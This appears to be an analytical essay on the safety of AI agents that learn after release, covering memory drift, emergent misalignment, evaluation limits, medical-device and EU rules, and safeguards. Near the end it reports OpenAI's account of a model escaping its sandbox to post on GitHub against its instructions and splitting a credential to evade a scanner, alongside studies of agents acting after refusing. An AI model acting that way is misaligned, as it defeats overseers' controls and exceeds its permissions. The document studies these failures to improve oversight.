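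In everyday use, some requests will also be malicious. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, mixed harmful tasks with related harmless ones and let agents save what they did as skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills. In 15 of them, the harm reappeared in a new session with only harmless requests. The researchers' safeguard cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness while the agents learned.

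### Learning that helps, and whether an agent can recognize it

The same experiments show why developers want agents to learn. In the selected SEABench tests, agents that had learned completed 47% of their tasks, compared with 36% for those that had not. Agents that learned also did better on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations Mao and colleagues tested. Learning can also make an agent safer, as when Fallah and colleagues' model got better at following its rules.

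To keep the useful updates and discard the harmful ones, an agent or its developer has to tell them apart. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this in simulated financial trading. The agents practiced on five episodes, and after each one they could revise a memory or a written skill. The researchers saved a copy at every stage and tested it on episodes new to the agent.

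The best method, SkillBoost, raised the trading score by 1.6 on unseen episodes of a familiar kind, but by only 0.5 when market conditions also changed. Another method gained 0.8 on the familiar kind and lost 0.3 under changed conditions, so what it had learned was too specific to the episodes it practiced on. When the researchers reversed the relation the agents had learned, no method reliably adapted within two further episodes. Two episodes is a short time to adapt, but Stephens expected this kind of change within a lifetime to hurt learners.

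Some methods test several candidate versions of a skill before saving one. Lin and colleagues compared these checks with an independent test on unseen episodes, and the two agreed only 56.9% of the time, or 55.8% with stricter rules for accepting an update. If agreement only means giving the same verdict of better or worse, chance agreement would be about 50%. The stricter rules halved the share of harmful updates that got through, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly by letting the agents change less. They also rejected improvements in 16.5% of decisions, compared with none before.

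Generating four candidates instead of one produced better candidates, but the method's choice fell further short of the best one. Generating more candidates is of limited use when the check that selects among them is poor, as Lo and Zhao's model of a wrong target also implies. These results concern trading skill, and a safety check might work better or worse.

Learning can also damage an agent's existing abilities, even if its weights never change. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that new memories can displace or compete with useful old ones, and that updates to workflows and skills also cause losses. Lin and colleagues found that learning did not always make declines more common, but could make the worst ones larger. After practice on unrelated tasks, SkillBoost's performance on the original task declined in 21% of cases, compared with 24% for an agent that learned nothing,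 whose results varied anyway. With another method, SkillOpt, the worst tenth of cases lost 12.7 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the agent that learned nothing.

### Drift within one long session

An agent's behavior can also change before anything reaches its persistent memory. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial programming agents. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so the questions could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

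A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no favorite programming language may name Python after a long coding session. An automated judge rated, from 0 to 3, how well each answer kept to an assistant's usual reserved style. In one session of more than 9,000 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text. In tests from September 2026, Opus 5 dropped by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Fable 5.1's drop was in between.

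The change was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. Unrelated sessions, and sessions with their parts shuffled, had a similar effect. This looks more like a reaction norm than learning, because the models were responding to the kind of text and not to particular events in it.

A stated fondness for Python is harmless, but in plain chat some models also wrote much longer answers or ignored formatting instructions. When three models continued the same programming task, though, the long history helped them use tools more accurately because it contained the relevant file names and error messages. The size of the drift is uncertain. Five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average change across the 57 sessions. In the 23-model test, every model read a session that Claude had produced, so the test did not measure how a model drifts in its own sessions.

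Other failures do build up. *Drift No More* (2026) tracked conversations among several agents and found that, as a conversation went on, the agents kept less to their roles and tasks and relied on increasingly outdated information. The pattern may differ because cooperating agents depend on one another's earlier messages, so mistakes can accumulate.

Ding and colleagues also examined 169 of the summaries that replace a full context and found that they neither removed nor worsened the change in style. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a more serious risk. A summary keeps what the current task needs, so it can drop a safety rule that was given at the start of the session and has not come up since.

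An agent can also break a rule that it still recognizes. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), several models refused a malicious request in words, then inspected files or made changes in later steps of the same run. The refusal was only text, and the surrounding program did not stop the run in response.

### When training changes the weights

Stored notes affect an agent only when it retrieves them, whereas training can alter its answers to any question. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code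 with a stated educational purpose. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the code and what the training examples imply about the writer's intentions.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models under the same conditions in November 2026. They trained each model on 13 sets of examples that earlier researchers had used to produce the effect, and tested it for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out any test question from the same subject as the training examples. For each behavior they calculated

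Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where *r* is the rate of the behavior before training and *r*′ is the rate afterward. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterward, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which could mean that newer models resist the effect better. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method could be applied to only part of it. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but had a value of 0.425 for deception. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes.

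Most of these training sets consist of deliberately bad examples, unlike ordinary use. However, Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which the effect followed from reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing the task properly. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A developer that trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, could run into either problem. If users often keep code that works but has a security hole they haven't noticed, the training rewards something close to Betley's examples. This is a conjecture, and Cursor's tests before each release might catch such a change.

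Training on different bad examples seems to affect the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the bad behavior of separately trained models to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three of the five most important locations were the same in every version. The training may bring out a tendency the model already had, as heat did in Waddington's flies.

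### How far these findings apply

The seven models Zhao and colleagues tested are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest from late 2025. Newer models do not clearly drift less. GPT 5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three models in SEABench but still failed 30% of the selected tests, and in *ContextEcho* the recent Opus 5 drifted more than any earlier model.

Language models did most of the grading, and some of them graded themselves. GPT-4o judged every answer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, including its own, although the researchers report that its verdicts agreed well with human judgments. In SEABench, Kimi K2.5 was one of the agents, and it also served as the judge and rewrote the tasks. A bias that affected an agent equally before and after learning would matter little to the comparison, but a judge that preferred cautious wording could score a change in style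 as a change in safety.

The benchmarks also use requests chosen to be dangerous, which an ordinary agent rarely gets. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. If GPT-4o behaved as it did on BrowserART, the rise from 37% to 50% would add 13 unsafe actions per 100,000 requests. That might be tolerable for an agent that books restaurants but not for one that can move money. The calculation leaves out cases like those in SEABench, where the agent's own habits cause harm after a harmless request, and nobody has a good estimate of how common these are.

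Evidence about commercial products is the scarcest. Ding and colleagues replayed transcripts from commercial programming agents through models instead of following the products in use. Xu and colleagues tested a real assistant on simulated conversations. None of these experiments followed the memory of a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini as real users built it up over months.

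## What tests before release can predict about a model that keeps learning

Buyers and regulators can rarely watch an assistant's memory build up over months, so they rely mostly on tests that the developer or an outside institute runs before release. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers, and in others experts try to provoke harmful behavior. All of them examine the version being released, so their results apply later only as far as the system in use still behaves like that version.

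### What the tests take for granted

Pacchiardi and colleagues find two assumptions in this practice: that behavior is the same for every user, and that it stays the same over time, so a question has the same possible answers, with the same probabilities, in June as in January. Both assumptions hold for a frozen model, but each form of adaptation breaks at least one.

| Form of adaptation | Change over time | Difference between users |
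|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Within a session, then the system resets | Only while their sessions last |
| Persistent memory | Across sessions, as the store grows | Lasting, if each user has a separate store |
| Weight updating | With each update | None if all users share the update, lasting if they have separate weights |

Developers also monitor models in use, but they tune the monitors on the version they released. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may raise alarms about requests the model has since learned to handle, or miss faults that developed after release.

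The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as it serves users. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware. After release, some users push back, many for good reasons such as testing their own company's defenses. CodeBot learns that giving way usually satisfies people, and its refusals weaken without any attack. Testing more often might not solve this, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests and could get better at passing them without becoming safer.

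Fazl Barez, who wrote the essay and worked on the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, counts only weight updates as continual learning, because a user can delete a harmful document from a memory but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights, but testers still need to examine memory, since the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments became less safe even though their weights were frozen.

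### Internal state and behavioral profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a changing system by its internal state z_{s,t}, where *s* is the session and *t* the turn. The state includes earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. The system's answer to an input *x* is a random draw from

p(· | z_{s,t}, x)

After each turn, the state changes in response to the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system it never changes.

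The state itself is a poor target for testing because it can contain billions of numbers, which nobody can compare directly with another system's. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose measuring a behavioral profile, b_{s,t}, which consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or telling the truth). They borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers describe people by fairly stable traits rather than by their whole life history. They call the path of a system's profile as it learns a trajectory.

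Changes in one part of the profile can spread to other parts. In one cited case, a developer rewarded a model for having a "nerdy" personality, and the model began to mention goblins more often.

The profile leaves out the particular facts a system has stored and the tools and permissions it has, which also affect its behavior. This is a serious gap for systems with memory. For example, an assistant that tells one patient about another's diagnosis may have been just as indiscreet at release but had no diagnosis to reveal.

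### Mapping and forecasting

Testers cannot examine a system after every change when each user's copy changes with every session. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers instead map the profiles a system can reach, with the likelihood of each, and forecast where a given copy is heading from its present state. The map matters most for ordinary use, because it shows how often harmless experience leads to a bad profile. Forecasts can reveal that a series of innocent-looking inputs is pushing the system toward a dangerous state, so they matter most against attackers.

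To draw the map, testers would use a sandbox that works roughly as follows.

1. Start many copies from the release snapshot.
2. Put each copy through a long series of sessions. The inputs can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the answers, or depend on what the system chooses to do.
3. Give feedback, and let the copies learn by the same mechanisms they will use after release.
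4. At regular intervals, switch off learning and measure the profile with ordinary tests.

The records then serve as training data for a monitor, a second model that predicts a system's later profile from its state and upcoming inputs. A useful monitor would also report how uncertain its forecast is. On a small scale, Bigelow and colleagues have similarly used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

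### Why some paths may be unpredictable

Both tools could fail for reasons familiar from dynamical systems, whose next state depends on their current one. The first is chaos, where tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the gap between two copies of a model doubles every ten sessions. A gap of 0.1 points, too small for a test to detect, would grow to 10 points after about 66 sessions. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same problem, although they know the governing equations well.

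The second is that a system may have several attractors, which are states that it settles into and tends to stay in. For example, an agent's notes about skipping confirmation could lead it to act in ways that produce more such notes. Which attractor a copy reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it, so sandbox tests may miss some of them. If one history in 1,000 leads to a bad attractor, 300 sandbox runs would miss it 74% of the time, but with a million users, about 1,000 would have a copy that reaches it.

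A test can show that a system is chaotic with one pair of diverging copies, or that it has a bad attractor with one bad run, but ruling out either problem requires a claim about every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy that AI systems could have both problems, and leave it to experiments to show how common the problems are.

They also suggest designing systems that are easier to test. One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies. The lineages in Lo and Zhao's model behave this way. If two agents send 50% and 60% of their orders to supplier A, and each closes half its gap to 80%, they move to 65% and 70%, and the difference halves. But predictable behavior can still be harmful, since the agents would approach a faulty target just as steadily.

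### Objections to testing trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that chaos and multiple attractors may be unavoidable in any general-purpose learner, but think that only experiments on existing systems can settle the question. Some might say that thorough testing is already impossible, because users build new agents around released models in ways that no developer foresaw. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this problem also needs work, and point out that these agents learn too.

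Developers could rely on filters that block harmful outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep such filters for clear cases, but a filter may miss a new ability or catch it too late. Researchers already run full tests on narrow learning systems after each learning step, but a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks and users for that.

The objection I find most persuasive is that developers already map what a model could become by fine-tuning and attacking it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these tests ignore the experience a model will gain in a particular deployment. That is a gap, but developers could close much of it by adding realistic histories to the tests they already run.

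*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, by researchers at a group called Aether, is more cautious. It says that continual learning largely doesn't exist yet in language models and leaves open whether the obstacles can be overcome. It favors steering developers toward plain-text memories, which people can read, edit and undo. Such memories would make many faults easier to find, but reading them would probably not have exposed the drift that Zhao and colleagues measured, because every entry was harmless.

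### How much a release score can explain

A simple model shows how drift weakens a release score. Suppose scores at release vary across models with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. Each model's later score is its release score plus its drift. If drift is unrelated to the release score and has a standard deviation of σ, the release score explains this share of the variation in later scores:

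10² / (10² + σ²)

This gives 80% when σ is 5, 50% when it is 10 and 20% when it is 20. If the scores also follow a bell curve and two models are chosen at random, the one that scores higher at release still scores higher later about 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, respectively.

The model assumes that the test has no measurement error, that scores have no ceiling, and that drift is independent of the release score. The last assumption is the most doubtful. More capable AI models might gain more from experience. Alternatively, weaker ones might have more room to improve, and learning would then hide differences between AI models, much as it hides inherited differences from selection. The next table shows the share explained when drift and release score are correlated.

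| Standard deviation of drift | Correlation +0.5 | No correlation | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 57% | 20% | 0% |

A shift that affects every model equally has no effect on these shares.

Zhao and colleagues' seven models come close to that case. On BrowserART, the standard deviation was about 17.5 points for their rates before learning and only 2.8 for the changes, and the rate before learning explains about 99% of the variation afterward. But all seven learned from the same kinds of task and used the same kind of memory, while real users' histories differ much more. If each user's history adds independent variation of 10 points, and σ is also 10, a release score explains only a third of the variation among individual copies.

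### How selection could weaken the tests

Competition could make release scores less informative over time. The argument has five steps.

1. Developers release only models whose snapshots pass their tests.
2. Models that pass still differ in how use changes them.
3. Customers keep the products that work best after weeks of use.
4. Developers carry the successful learning methods over to later versions.
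5. Traits that appear only after learning can therefore spread without passing any test.

Suppose two assistants each act unsafely in 5% of cases at release. After a month of use, one completes 55% of its tasks and is unsafe in 5% of cases, while the other completes 75% and is unsafe in 20%. If customers start out evenly divided between them and 90% end up with the more capable one, the unsafe rate across all customers rises from 12.5% to 18.5%, even though both assistants scored 5% in the release tests.

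Screening also reduces the differences among released models. If developers stop releasing models with poor scores, the standard deviation of release scores might fall from 10 points to 5. With a drift of 10 points, the share that the release score explains then falls from 50% to 20%, even though the test is just as accurate and drift has not increased.

Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the same commercial incentives shape both the models and the methods for checking them. As companies learn what evaluators look for, a model can come to behave differently in tests than in use.

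The third step has the least evidence, because nobody has shown that customers choose products for how well they learn. The argument also requires that unsafe drift come with useful learning. In Das and colleagues' tests, the agents that had learned completed more tasks and also failed more often on safety, but this is only weak evidence for the link because the tests were selected.

The argument also fails if learning methods change little between versions, because the old version's drift then predicts the new one's. When σ is 20, a release score alone explains only 20%. If the previous version's drift predicts the new version's to within a standard deviation of 5, the score and that drift together explain 95%.

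### Testing with real conversations

Developers could also avoid the problem by testing models on realistic experience. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

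When the rate of a type of misbehavior, such as sexual content, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all predictions, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It also badly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments.

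Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. A system that recognizes one of Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandboxes might also behave differently there.

The method measures how a new model responds to a given history, but not how it would change with use, because it generates only one reply and the history comes from an older model's conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but these models were not building up months of memory or updating their weights. Even without such learning, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's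 instructions may explain some of this variation.

Outside testers don't have access to private conversations with AI models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public collections as a substitute. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 for each model, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private ones.

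### Giving one model several histories

A biologist measures a reaction norm by raising genetically identical organisms in different conditions. A tester can similarly give copies of one release snapshot different histories, then switch off learning and ask them all the same questions. This is easier than biology in some ways, because the copies are exact and the questions need not change their memory. But the possible histories vary far more than a few temperatures or diets.

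The comparison needs a fixed set of questions, as *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that study, an email agent worked in order through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its unsafe answers mounted up over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, partly because the messages became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

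They therefore built memories from the first 200 interactions in a series, the first 400, and so on, and tested each memory with the same 40 questions. They counted an unsafe answer as caused by memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could be traced to something stored in the memory. The rate of such answers is q_a(ℓ), where *a* is the memory design and ℓ is the number of interactions. Plotted against ℓ, this rate is the design's reaction norm, with length of history as the condition.

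The slopes differed greatly between the eight designs. In simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached rates of 30% to 50%, while one that relied on recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs, but the upward trend remained. That persistence is mildly encouraging for forecasters, because a strongly chaotic system should be sensitive to order.

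These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that at least one design had already answered unsafely, and their AI judge was too strict. In an audited sample, the judge attributed 161 unsafe answers to memory, and a human annotator agreed on only 81. The researchers argue that such errors are equally likely at every length of history, so the errors can't produce the trend. I'm less sure, because the judge sometimes mistook people's own records for someone else's, and a longer memory contains more such records.

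Their second experiment needed no judge. They placed recognizable passwords and keys in the files of personal assistants such as OpenClaw and checked whether these appeared in the assistants' output. The leak rate rose with the amount of harmless memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. For GPT-5.4 it leveled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on another, a difference of only four of the 20 test tasks.

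*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The longer conversations exposed more unsafe behavior, especially from mistakes that built up over several steps. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a "tenure crossover" in the rankings of memory designs. If the best design for a new user is not the best for a long-standing one, a test at a single point in a user's history can pick the wrong design.

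*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning with a gain score, which separates what a system learns during the test from what it could already do. In its tests, agents often inferred too much from their latest observations, and plain in-context learning did better than dedicated memory systems.

Tests of models that update their weights need an extra control, because training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a test for self-driving software, repeats the training with a different random starting point to separate this variation from the effect of the order of updates. Biologists likewise raise several siblings in each condition. *ContinualDrive* also compares each updated version with the starting version and counts the cases that got worse.

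### What such tests cost

Testing a model repeatedly as it learns takes many more answers than testing a snapshot. Suppose a tester follows Al-Tawaha and colleagues' procedure through a series of 4,000 interactions, asking 40 questions after every 200. The model must answer 800 questions with each memory design, compared with 40 in a snapshot test. Eight designs need 6,400 answers, plus another 6,400 without memory for comparison. If the tester rebuilds the memory from the beginning for each checkpoint, the model must also process 42,000 interactions per design. Saving the memory at each checkpoint would cut this to 4,000.

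Testing 20 users' histories instead of one would multiply the work by 20, and a developer that releases a version every few hours would not have time to repeat the tests for each release.

As costs rise, testers often run only part of a test. According to *MemRiskBench* (2026), they may run just 20% of it, and the usual ways of choosing that part tend to leave out rare, severe events. *MemRiskBench* has 120 scripted episodes. If three of them revealed a severe fault, a random 20% of the episodes would miss all three about half the time.

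## Rules and safeguards for systems that change after approval

If repeating every test after every change is impractical, someone has to decide which changes require new tests. Regulators of medical devices faced this decision early, because makers of diagnostic software wanted to keep retraining their models on new patients' data. In the United States, a maker must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

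### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new review. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts.

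- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterward.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

The FDA also recommends that a maker's plan state how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or devices will change differently at each hospital. An authorized plan is binding, and the FDA can seize the device if the maker departs from it.

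One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new review before marketing the monitor for this use, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It also needs a new review, although the plan included the change.

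The monitor's maker has to compare each update with the original device, which matters if updates are frequent. In a hypothetical case, the original detects 90% of emergencies and an update may lower that rate by up to five percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates that each lost four points would all pass, and detection would fall to 70%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because detection would be eight points lower.

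Few device makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers could not identify what discourages makers from using them.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the protocol, it could not be more than ten points worse than the original. In a test on 300 patients, the new version found 37 of the 83 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 who did not. The original found 34 and wrongly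 flagged 29 in the same group. These differences could be due to chance, but the protocol did not require an improvement. When a patient's lung capacity is unknown, the system uses the original version.

Fibresolve's maker is among the affiliations listed on the study. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if a maker kept choosing updates by their scores on those patients, it would gradually fit its model to them. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

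The plans suit occasional retraining better than continual learning. None of the FDA's six examples is a device that updates itself, although the agency will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

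Generative AI, which includes language models, makes it harder to list changes in advance. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026 and invited comments until October 19, but the paper is neither a policy nor a draft of one. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device could change through its underlying model, its instructions or the way it retrieves information. Another company may control the underlying model, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that device makers may have to monitor that model as well as their own. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring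 afterward.

### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring system learns from how well the people it recommended do their jobs. It gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so an early bias against one group produces no evidence that could correct it.

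Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system and its performance don't count if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A hiring system could therefore retrain every week without a new assessment if the provider had planned and documented the changes, but using it to choose whom to promote could require one.

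*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the planned changes must be, and calls the FDA's plan the most developed model outside the EU. A plan with too little detail could allow a system to get much worse for one group. Suppose a provider promises only that a hiring system's error rate will stay below 5%. At first the rate is 4% for everyone. After a year of learning, it is 16% for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and 3% for the rest. The overall rate is 4.3%, so the system is still within its limit. The FDA avoids this problem by asking makers to test subgroups separately.

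These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. They must keep their technical documentation up to date, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign it monitor the most powerful models after release and update a model's risk report if a change materially undermines their earlier conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools and more computing power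 during use. These are mostly changes made by the developer, so it is less clear when memory that a model accumulates through ordinary use would require an updated report.

### When developers retest their own models

Developers' own safety frameworks have a similar gap. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, and existing ones if a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature, makes the earlier safety report insufficient. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, set a goal of testing after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of fine-tuning progress.

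Adding memory to an assistant could count as a major new feature under OpenAI's rule. But none of these triggers depends on what the model stores afterward, so they would miss the drift that Zhao and colleagues measured. To cover such drift, a rule would need a trigger based on experience, such as a set number of sessions after which the model is retested.

Developers can also retest after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first released it to a limited group inside the company, where it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but a public project's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then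 submitted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later to avoid detection.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

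This is the company's own account, and it gives no catch rates. The clean record covers only a few weeks of limited use, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month. OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence and does not discuss whether stored memories or learning during use should lead to new tests.

### What the safeguards achieve and what they give up

Update gates, which test each change before it takes effect, have the most direct evidence, and both Fibresolve's maker and Cursor use them. But a gate is only as good as its test. The checks that Lin and colleagues studied were probably little better than chance, and stricter checks also blocked more improvements. Gates also delay learning. A company can wait months for a better scan reader, but an agent that needs approval for every note will repeat its mistakes while it waits.

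Resetting a system to its release snapshot removes useful habits along with harmful ones. In the break-even example, the learner has to guess on its first two choices, and it would have to guess again after each reset.

| Choices between resets | Learner's average accuracy | Advantage over the fixed strategy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 0 |
| 10 | 82% | 12 |
| 20 | 86% | 16 |
| 100 | 89.2% | 19.2 |

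In this example, a reset every 20 choices preserves most of the benefit of learning. An agent that needs hundreds of choices to learn a job would lose much more of it.

Rollback returns a system to a recent saved version, so it loses only what it has learned since then. But the developer has to work out when the fault began. If an agent picks up a bad habit on day 10 and nobody notices until day 40, rolling back to day 9 also removes a month of good lessons. Rollback also can't undo what the system has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had submitted to GitHub, but other participants in the project had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

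Deleting old memories automatically is less drastic than a reset, but the evidence for it is indirect. A memory design that relied on recent material did better in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests than designs that searched widely, but it differed from them in other ways. Automatic deletion could even make some attacks easier, because Yang and colleagues found that planted text had less influence when the agent already had many harmless conversations in memory.

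Expiry also removes lessons that are useful but rarely needed. Suppose an agent needs a certain note at random times, once every 60 days on average, and the system deletes any note that goes unused for 30 days. About 61% of the time, the note will be gone when the agent next needs it. A safety rule that seldom comes up would be just as likely to disappear, so safety rules need to be exempt from expiry.

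Developers can also limit what a system may learn, as the FDA's plans do by keeping a device to its intended use. For agents, one option is to let them edit their notes but not their tools. Das and colleagues' results support this, since updates to tools led to failures most often, and a monitor had the most trouble catching those failures. But this restriction also prevents agents from building useful tools. Prohibiting all learning would remove all of its benefits. Filtering out harmful notes would preserve more of them, but it does nothing about drift that comes from harmless notes. Training a model to resist modification can also reduce its general knowledge.

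Monitoring during use is the only one of these safeguards that can respond while an agent is misbehaving, and it doesn't undo what the agent has learned. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor stops 90% of those sessions and 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would stop 90 bad ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 false alarms for every real one. Users might then start letting the model continue without checking. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.
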